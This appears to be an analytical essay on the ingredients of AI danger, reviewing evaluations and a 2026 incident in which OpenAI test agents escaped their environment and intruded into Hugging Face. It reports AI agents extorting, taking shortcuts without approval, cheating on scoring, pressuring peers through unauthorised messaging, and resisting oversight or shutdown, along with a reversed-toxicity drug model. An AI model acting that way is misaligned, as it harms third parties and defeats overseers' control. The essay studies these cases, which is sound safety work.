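Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested models as agents in fictional companies. It varied separately whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's and whether the model was threatened with replacement. A model that misbehaves when threatened with replacement, without any conflict over goals, is probably trying to preserve itself, while one that misbehaves when the goals conflict but its position is secure is protecting its goal. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that some models did resort to extortion and leaking information. But manipulating the models' awareness that they were being tested also changed their behaviour, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real company.

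Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built a less dramatic test and ran it on ten newer models. It has seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. Each task comes in eight versions that change conditions such as permission, stakes and whether the official procedure works. Each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

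The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rate depended heavily on the version:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

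The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is good evidence that the behaviour served a goal. Permission was the same in both versions, but the models almost never took a shortcut that didn't help. GPT-OSS-20B did the opposite with the useless key. The models also adapted to obstacles. In 74 of the 83 runs where a review of the records confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task, the model had tried the official route first.

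Even when the official route was blocked, the models took the shortcut in only 18% of runs. When the budget task could not be completed by official means, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Both could presumably have made the same transfer as GLM-5.1, so the difference is more likely one of propensity than ability. No cases in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, which would matter for a system that handles thousands of tasks a day.

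Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. The models that broke rules were trying to finish their assigned task, and simple measures often stopped them. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts in blocked tasks from 13 of 18 to 4 of 18.

*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tests for strategic behaviour by varying how much of a game remains. If a model's aversion to oversight or capability restrictions exists only because they would hurt its performance in the game, the aversion should fade in the final round. For most models it didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses persisted, and the Claude models' aversions grew stronger. GPT-5's aversion to capability restrictions lost statistical significance, but the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, which is weak support for strategic reasoning. Training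 may just have taught the models to avoid certain things. A learned aversion to shutdown could still cause trouble, but a system is easier to stop if it isn't planning around a shutdown.

### The argument from long tasks

Soares expects the evidence to change as AI systems take on longer projects. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that being able to finish such projects and appearing to want things are almost the same property:

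1. A long project in a complicated world will run into obstacles nobody foresaw.
2. A system that wandered off towards a new target after each obstacle would rarely finish.
3. A system that does finish reliably must therefore keep returning to one target, whatever gets in the way. Soares calls this wanting something "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings.
4. The target doesn't have to be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans invented birth control.
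5. If people then try to shut the system down, they are one more obstacle.

Some evidence links persistence to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated with performance on software repairs at r = 0.95. But better models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation doesn't prove that adaptability improved the repairs. Rising time horizons also suggest growing persistence, since an agent that kept changing its target couldn't finish a day's work.

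The last two steps are much less secure. A later review of the essay accepts the link between long tasks and wanting, but lists three ways the danger could still be avoided. A system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that ahead of the project. Its persistence might not extend to acting against the people it works for. Or developers could keep people involved and avoid building fully autonomous systems. GPT-5.5's behaviour in the budget task fits the first possibility, since it left the job unfinished and broke no rule.

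A system may also persist only for the length of an assignment. A model could work persistently on a database one day and a marketing plan the next without having a lasting goal of its own. Soares's argument shows why it needs to overcome obstacles within each project, but not that anything has to carry over to the next. This distinction matters less the longer a project lasts.

### What would decide between the two readings

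Soares and Hägele et al. disagree less than they seem to, because Soares mainly explains how systems succeed, while Hägele et al. measure how they fail. An agent that completes 95 of 100 long projects is persistent even if its five failures have nothing in common. Sohl-Dickstein also expects smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve. The remaining disagreement is whether a very capable system would fail by pursuing a wrong target or by having no stable target.

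To settle this, experimenters would need long projects on which the training score differs slightly from what people want. For example, they could train billing agents to minimise complaints when the company wants correct bills. They would then run each agent many times on new projects with random obstacles, including a manager's instruction to stop.

If Soares is right, as agents become able to handle longer projects, more of their failures should lead to the same unwanted outcome by different routes. One agent might hide the complaints form, another might pay customers to keep quiet, and both would work around the manager when stopping would mean more complaints. If Hägele and colleagues are right, the failures should have unrelated outcomes, some with more complaints and some with fewer, even as projects get longer.

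The experimenters should count steady failures as well as calculate the share of all failures that are steady. Suppose an old agent fails 200 times in 1,000 projects and 10% of those failures are steady, while its successor fails 50 times in the same projects and 40% are steady. The steady share quadruples, but the number stays at 20. On equally long projects, a rising number would support Soares's view, and a number that fell towards zero as agents improved would support that of Hägele and colleagues.

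Comparing runs isn't enough, because an agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each run and then pursue it single-mindedly for a month. The failures would look scattered, but any one of them could do serious harm. Experimenters would therefore also have to track each run from beginning to end. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) proposes measuring an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. An agent that drifted little from a wrong goal would be dangerous even if no two runs shared a goal.

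As a final check, researchers could give some of the agents a different goal, such as finding as many billing errors as possible, which would increase complaints. If both groups evaded the instruction to stop, but only when stopping would interfere with their own goal, instrumental convergence would be the best explanation. If they evaded it just as often when stopping would not affect their goal, a habit learned in training would be more likely.

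## Whether danger requires generality

An AI system that pursued one goal with perfect consistency could still be harmless if it only considered actions within a narrow domain, which is the reason for counting generality as an ingredient of danger. But a narrow tool can also help someone do great harm, so whether danger requires generality depends largely on whether the harm in question is loss of control or misuse.

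### How a field confines a search

A chess engine searches only within the game because the legal moves are easy to list and knowing about anything beyond the board wouldn't improve its play. Programs for chess and Go have become far better than any human and have found plans that surprise experts. But no such program is known to have tried to shut down other programs on its computer, even though the extra processing power would help it win.

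Chess programs may not model the outside world because they aren't intelligent enough, or because training selects against it. Suppose a network can examine a million positions per move and spends 1% of that effort on modelling its operators. It then examines 10,000 fewer positions and plays slightly worse, so training on chess results alone would remove the habit long before it became useful. Both explanations fit existing programs, but they imply different predictions about much larger ones. For chess, the second seems stronger, because training doesn't reward even the beginnings of modelling anything outside the game.

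Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to narrow agents. A developer can train an agent on limited data for one task, or train it to copy what a general model does on that task. The developer can also limit the agent's actions to the same field, such as driving a car or operating robotic equipment for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues think the remaining chance of losing control may then be small enough to accept, but they warn that narrow agents could collude, and a group of them could have broader abilities than any one agent.

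A system with a narrow field can still be dangerous. Suppose a company trains an agent only to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The agent would be much less general than an ordinary chatbot, but its field would include servers, passwords, monitoring software and the command that would stop it, so it could search for ways to avoid a shutdown. The danger depends on whether a system's field includes the people and machines that control it, which is more likely when the system is more general.

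This supports Carlsmith's list, which requires strategic awareness but not generality. Breadth would still make the hacking agent more dangerous. An agent that understood only computers could do nothing if staff unplugged the network, whereas a general one might have persuaded them not to.

### Whether research is like chess

Many of the hoped-for benefits of advanced AI would come from science, so it matters whether a research system can be confined in the same way. Two researchers who expect such systems to be dangerous debated this online with a commenter who disagreed.

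The commenter argued that a system could choose its outputs for their scientific quality, much as a chess engine chooses moves for their strength in the game. A fusion rocket design would change the world if people built it, but a system whose developers never reward real-world results needn't have chosen the design for that effect. The commenter also denied that merely knowing about the world would give a system goals in it.

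The researchers replied that people decide what counts as good research partly by how convincing it is and how much it helps their own projects. A system trained on those judgements has to model the people who make them. They also doubted that anyone could define a good rocket without mentioning what happens when it flies, since a design that ignores weak spots in the metal will fail. Developers only know how to describe a successful cancer treatment in terms of a future state where the patient is alive and well.

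The two sides came closest to agreeing on a compromise in which a system could look for the design that would work best if imaginary engineers built it in an imaginary world. The commenter broadly accepted this, but warned against including too much detail in that world, such as people who might try to block construction.

An invented example shows why the detail in a simulation matters. Suppose a system compares two reactor designs in a simulation that contains only physics. Design A works with probability 0.9 and design B with probability 0.8, so the system picks A. If the simulation also includes a regulator who rejects A 30% of the time and B 5% of the time, A's score falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and B's to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. The system then picks B, which is reasonable. But the new simulation also allows a third plan, which is to submit A with a misleading safety report that cuts rejections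 to 5%. This plan scores highest, at 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. It wasn't available in the physics-only simulation, which contained no one to mislead.

Research therefore resembles chess to the extent that it can be simulated without including people. This seems feasible for designing a magnet but not for running a clinical trial. The commenter conceded that a system that automated all of science, including experiments, would have to act in the world and would be dangerous.

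Leaving the practical work and the planning to people limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a researcher works 12 hours a day and wants AI to speed up the work thirtyfold, using tasks that would each take a person four hours. The AI would have to complete 90 tasks a day, leaving the researcher eight minutes to check each result and set the next task. Under that pressure, many researchers would let the system plan the whole project, including how to use their colleagues and budget.

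### Mathematics as a self-contained field

Mathematics is the clearest recent example of powerful search in a field whose subject matter doesn't include people. In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on what happens after somebody reads it, and a proof checker can score it without human judgment. As long as the checker is secure, persuading a manager or acquiring money can't make an invalid proof pass. Even the researchers who expected scientific AI to be dangerous accepted that success in formal proof, as in chess, is defined without reference to the future of the world.

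The 2026 results count against the idea that deep understanding and strong optimisation are dangerous wherever they occur together, because the proofs caused little or no direct physical harm. They could still do harm indirectly. A much faster method for factoring large numbers would be pure mathematics, but criminals could use it to break some kinds of encryption.

The case is weaker evidence about narrow systems than it seems, because a self-contained task doesn't require a narrow model. A model that reads problems in ordinary language and writes papers about them has presumably learned about much more than mathematics. Someone could give the same model a different prompt and some tools and ask it to run a project among people, which nobody can do with a chess engine. The safety comes from the task, the checker and the limited access, all of which a user could change in an afternoon. If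 the model could also rent computers, even the goal of proving a theorem would give it a reason to acquire more of them.

### A drug-discovery model with its score reversed

The best-known example of a dangerous narrow system comes from chemistry. In 2022, researchers reported altering a program that proposes new medicines. It normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic, and they made it reward predicted toxicity instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that it generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the program predicted to be more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The researchers used publicly available data, according to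 *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*.

A simplified score shows how small the change was. Suppose the program subtracts predicted toxicity from predicted medical usefulness. A molecule rated 0.7 for usefulness and 0.1 for toxicity scores 0.6, and one rated 0.6 for usefulness and 0.9 for toxicity scores −0.3. If the program adds toxicity instead, the same predictions give scores of 0.8 and 1.5, and the more toxic molecule ranks first. A developer can't delete the program's knowledge of toxicity without making the search for medicines worse, because the program needs it to rule out unsafe molecules.

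This program combined useful predictions about one small field with a powerful search. It had no model of people or institutions and no means of acting, so it posed essentially no risk of escaping control. If danger were the product of understanding, optimisation and generality, the program would score close to zero, which would badly understate the risk of misuse.

It is less clear how much harm the program could have done. The researchers made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* stresses that the researchers showed how easily someone can redirect such a search, not that the results were toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI. This is a good objection to treating a list of new poisons as a catastrophe, since somebody would still have to make one and use it. The objection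 is weaker if a tool could help create something much worse than existing weapons.

Biological tools raise the worry that AI could be dangerous without being general. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes them as narrow but highly capable AI trained on biological data. The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated 57 of the most advanced ones. They classed 13 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning that each needs its own follow-up assessment, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The other 29 fell into neither group. All 57 are specialised, so being narrow doesn't determine whether a tool is dangerous. The ratings concern what people could do with the tools, not harm that anyone has done. Biological tools have made steady, incremental progress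 since March 2026, according to a spring 2026 review listed in NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*.

In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead contrasts biological tools with chatbots. People mainly fear that chatbots will help novices do what experts can already do, whereas some biological tools could advance the science and make deadlier viruses possible. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate risk and AI-assisted pathogen design the most serious one in the long term. The most serious risk in this field may therefore depend more on deep capability in biology than on general capability.

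### When a general agent operates the tools

A specialised tool still needs someone to operate it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI companies, points out that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own code and interpret technical results. General AI agents could take over much of this work. The brief distinguishes between lowering the barriers for people without expertise and increasing the maximum harm that experts could cause.

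An example with invented numbers illustrates why a novice could gain more from a general assistant than from a specialised tool. Suppose a harmful project has five stages and fails if any stage fails. An expert with an 80% chance at each stage succeeds 33% of the time, and a novice with a 20% chance at each succeeds 0.03% of the time. A specialised tool that makes one stage certain raises the expert's chance of success to 41% but the novice's to only 0.16%. A general assistant that raises the novice's chance at every stage to 50% raises their overall chance to about 3%, nearly a hundred times their chance without help. The example ignores the severity of the harm, where a specialised tool could make the larger difference.

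The evidence that agents can already do this is limited. A Frontier Model Forum brief cites a RAND evaluation from June 2026 in which language-model agents managed the initial steps of choosing and operating several biological tools. That is far from completing a project. Laboratory trials with novices are a better test of how much AI helps. The brief also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools won't be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

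A narrow tool can be dangerous without general abilities of its own because its user supplies them. When the user is an AI agent, the agent and the tool may each look acceptable separately but be dangerous together, so the Frontier Model Forum wants evaluators to test them in combination. This partly supports the view that danger comes from combining world understanding with goal-directed optimisation, even in cases of misuse, but the elements are spread across an agent, a tool and a person with a harmful aim.

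### Removing one field from a general model

Developers could also do the reverse and make a general model ignorant of one dangerous field. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. Their simplest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In a later stage of training, a second filter checked the flagged documents more closely and cleared nearly half, so a word list alone deletes a lot of harmless science.

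O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on relatively harmless knowledge that tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

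On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their abilities outside biology did not noticeably decline. The filtering also remained substantially effective through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

The experimenters then gave the models a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. World understanding therefore includes at least stored facts and the ability to use new ones, and filtering removes only the stored facts. A model with a search tool could look up many of them. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool, so the model might add little. Another safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes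 the topic, stopped models from using the passages. None of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on propensities. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, while a propensity such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge and can emerge without such documents.

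If that is right, developers can separate world understanding from the other ingredients one field at a time, but only where the knowledge is specialised. The knowledge that matters for loss of control is not specialised, because novels, news reports and office emails all contain evidence that people supervise machines, sometimes switch them off and can be persuaded. A filter that removed all of this evidence would probably leave a model unfit for most work. The experiment used small models that couldn't act as agents, so it can't show whether a much more capable system would work out the missing biology from related subjects.

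### Which harms need breadth

The two kinds of harm therefore give different rankings of the same systems. These are rough judgements, not measurements:

| System | Danger of loss of control | Danger of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Negligible | Negligible |
| Drug-discovery model | Negligible | Serious, if the user has the skills to act on its results |
| Agent trained only for hacking | Some, since its field includes its own controls | Serious |
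| General model that only submits proofs to a checker | Low while it stays confined | Low, apart from results such as faster factoring |
| General agent without dangerous biology | Little changed by the filtering | Lower in biology, unless it can look up what is missing |

Loss of control requires a system broad enough to represent the people and machines that could stop it, and more breadth gives it more ways to respond when they try. A narrow system can still be misused, because a person can supply both the breadth and the goal. A law that targeted only systems with all three of Aguirre's properties would therefore miss the drug-discovery model, and filtering biology out of a general agent would do little to stop it from resisting a shutdown.

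General agents and specialised tools can also be dangerous in combination. The Frontier Model Forum expects future agents to carry out parts of biological work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to detect or interrupt. An agent that had escaped control could use the same specialised tools as a human attacker. Its broad abilities would make it hard to stop, and the tools would determine much of the damage it could do.

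## What incidents and trials show about each ingredient

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to. The agents ran on general models with extensive knowledge of software, and they worked on their tasks for days, so the incident seems to contain every ingredient of the combination view. It also involved weakened safeguards, more access than OpenAI meant to give, and tasks that may have been impossible. Separating these causes requires cases where one changes while the others stay roughly the same.

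### A narrow goal that the agents could not reach

Each agent was assigned to break into one piece of test software through one specified weakness, a narrow goal that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that led from the assignment to the intrusion: cheating for a better score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating with other agents without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals.

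Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents wrote as they reasoned. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used AI tools to classify the motives of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several motives: 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

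The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or login details fit instrumental convergence, since a narrow goal gave them a reason to gather access. Training may also explain part of this, because OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training sometimes rewarded these attempts, so the agents may have collected access partly out of habit, like the model that kept picking up a useless key in a maze.

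Self-preservation fits the evidence less well. Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One had a large budget left but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents that expected to fail anyway had little to lose, so their behaviour doesn't refute the argument that a goal gives a system reasons to keep running. But it shows that a group of agents can become more dangerous while some of its members give up their own chances of success.

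The agents understood software very well, but they kept going because they misunderstood how the test was scored. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answers. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed. A more accurate world model would probably have made these agents less dangerous that week, though they would still have cheated.

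### Where the new goal came from

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone had connected the intrusion to OpenAI. It correctly described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but speculated that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. From the outside, agents cheating on a test looked much like agents working for a criminal, so the intrusion didn't reveal who had supplied the goal.

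Levine writes that hundreds of agents got the goal of hacking the site from another AI agent, not from a human. This is true of the choice of target, but METR's figures suggest that the goal had a more mixed origin. Only 25 of the 100 agents joined partly because another agent had given them a job or a share of the work. Nearly all of them wanted information about the scoring, and their own assignments gave them a reason to want it. OpenAI supplied the original goal, and the agents turned it into a plan to cheat and spread the idea of looking for help at Hugging Face through their messages to one another.

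Agents could also overcome another agent's reluctance by sending messages. One agent noted that its task didn't authorise it to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it now had permission. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and it thinks the unauthorised communication resulted from that training.

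Most agents whose reasoning METR examined recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the shared message board joined the attack. A few refused, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have been manipulative. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did so.

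The agents that refused had much the same abilities as the agents that took part, so ability didn't determine what an agent would do. This counts against the claim that the ingredients are sufficient, at least for a single agent. A few refusals made little difference to the group as a whole.

People could still stop the agents, so the incident wasn't a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the main model within days of tracing the suspicious activity to its own agents. But it didn't notice that activity until 19 July, about a week after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

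### Why one incident cannot rank the causes

OpenAI calls the incident a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. The list could also include the missing safeguards and the service that connected agents OpenAI meant to keep apart. If removing any one of these five conditions would have prevented the intrusion, then each is fully responsible for it, and the shares of responsibility add up to 500%. To find out which condition matters most, researchers need to compare how often trouble occurs with and without each one.

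Evidence from a single incident also leaves out the agents that caused no trouble. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. METR's transcripts come from agents connected with the incident, so they can't show whether those agents were more persistent or knowledgeable than the ones that never found the board.

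The mix of models does not establish that persistence caused the agents to join. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale. If 95% of all agents launched also ran the research model, then agents running either model would have joined at the same rate. The research model had also trained while agents were already improvising message boards, and that experience could explain its behaviour without any difference in persistence.

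Another weakness in METR's evidence is that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found that it often made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The broad outline is reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately, but the counts of motives are much less reliable.

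### Same models, different conditions

OpenAI's investigation also produced comparisons that come closer to an experiment. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

Both groups of tasks used the same models and environment, and differed mainly in whether an agent could reach its goal by the permitted route. This supports the difference-making reading of "explains" for goal-directed optimisation, since persistence matters most when an agent is blocked from its goal. It also agrees with laboratory tests in which models took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official procedure didn't work. However, agents probably spent longer on the unsolved tasks, which gave them more time to come across the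 message board.

The same problem affects a comparison of reasoning effort. OpenAI allowed some agents to reason for much longer than others, and those agents were more likely to use the board. Extra reasoning lets a model search more without adding to what it learned in training, so the difference could come from stronger optimisation, but it could also come from having more time to find the board. If every agent has a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, an agent that works for 5 hours finds it about 5% of the time, and one that works for 50 hours finds it about 39% of the time, even if both search in the same way. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by showing every agent the board at the start.

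Changing the instructions and the program around the model made the largest difference. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same model ran with the instructions and surrounding program that customers get. Its trained knowledge, skills and breadth were unchanged.

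This is strong evidence that the three ingredients in a model don't determine how dangerous it is. A supporter of the combination view could reply that "one system" includes the surrounding program, and that the customer version pursues a different goal because it is instructed to stay within bounds. That would preserve the view, but much of the danger would then be explained by which goals and limits people give a system rather than by how well it pursues goals.

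OpenAI changed the instructions and the program together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. OpenAI also designed the test after learning what had gone wrong. And a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents can share what they find. If the share of agents that break out fell from 10% to 0.1%, 10 out of 10,000 would still break out. In July, a single agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others.

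A related experiment would give the same harmful requests to one model twice, once as a chatbot that can only answer and once as an agent with tools. If the agent complied more often, the model's knowledge couldn't explain the difference, but goal-directedness might not explain it either. The developer may have trained the model to refuse mainly in conversations, so a request in the middle of a long task may not resemble the ones it learned to refuse. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenters would need a third version, an agent with the same tools that was also trained to refuse during long tasks.

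Safeguards against harmful requests also depend on the setting in other ways. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

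People's decisions mattered too. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If so, weak oversight was as necessary to this incident as anything inside the models, which is what people who attribute the danger to access and institutions would expect.

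### Knowledge in a laboratory

A biology trial changed a different ingredient, the knowledge available to people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

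The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. The share of participants who reached a given step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

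So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. With the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

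The trial only weakly supports the difference-making reading of world understanding. The AI models performed well on written biology tests, but the novices using them had to ask the right questions, spot wrong answers and do the work by hand. The models often gave wrong answers on one task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Much of what the participants lacked was skill that is easier to learn by watching someone.

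The internet group could also look up a great deal, so the trial measured how much AI helped beyond a search engine, not how much people gain from having the knowledge at all. It provides no direct evidence about loss of control, because the experimenters set the goal and the AI couldn't operate the equipment.

The trial's models are also well over a year old. GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day, and newer systems make fewer mistakes on some of the same work. A repeat with current models might find a larger effect, but comparing the two trials wouldn't isolate world understanding, since newer models also plan better and people have had more practice using them. A better design would give old and new models to similar novices in the same laboratory at the same time. Some participants would use an agent that manages the whole project, and others would use a chatbot that only answers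 questions.

### Persuasion at machine speed and human speed

Persuasion uses knowledge of people, and a system could try to persuade its overseers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. As a baseline, others chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

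| Human persuaders | Change they produced, compared with the baseline | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7).

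This comparison is unusually clean because slowing the AI doesn't change its knowledge or its goal. It changes how much the AI can write in a conversation, which is closer to an affordance than to understanding. The result therefore supports the difference-making reading for affordances. World understanding still matters, since even the slowed AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, but the unrestricted AI's lead over them seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

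In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it, because the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and people who donate to a children's charity may be glad they did. Persuading an engineer to give an AI system more access would be a closer test.

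Language models are well suited to written conversation, and the experiments can't show how they would do in a meeting or against a colleague who had reason to distrust them. The experimenters also told the AI what to argue for, so the results show a dangerous capability but not a propensity to use it. On their own, they fit misuse better than loss of control. They would matter for loss of control if a system with its own goal could use the same skill, and the skill does not depend on who chose the goal.

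### The cases side by side

The table shows what changed in each case. It includes the drug-discovery program whose developers reversed its toxicity score, because that program is the only narrow system among the cases.

| Case | World understanding | Optimisation | Generality | Access | Who supplied the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Good on software, wrong about the scoring | Persistent | High | More than OpenAI intended | OpenAI set the task, agents chose the target |
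| Solved and unsolved tasks | Same | Met more obstacles on unsolved tasks | Same | Same at the start | OpenAI |
| Less and more reasoning effort | Same training | Increased | Same | Same at the start | OpenAI |
| Test and customer versions of a model | Same training | Same ability, different limits | Same | May have differed | OpenAI |
| Novices without and with AI | Increased by advice | Left to the novices | High in the AI | Same laboratory | Experimenters |
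| Persuasive AI at full and human speed | Same | Same aim | Same | Reduced by limits on writing | Experimenters |
| Drug-discovery program | Good in one small field | Same search, reversed objective | Very low | None | Researchers |

The table's clearest comparisons are for access and the instructions people give, partly because these are easy to change without retraining a model. Two comparisons vary optimisation, but both come from the same incident, and both differences could be due to agents having more time. World understanding varies only in the biology trial, where people had to carry out everything the AI suggested.

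No comparison varies generality while holding the other ingredients fixed. The drug-discovery program is narrow, but it also had no access and no model of people, so any of these could explain why it didn't escape anyone's control. The agents in July used general abilities to divide up work, argue about tactics and put pressure on one another, but a specialised hacking agent might have entered the same systems without those abilities. A fair test would give a specialised agent and a general one, equally good at hacking, the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the environment.

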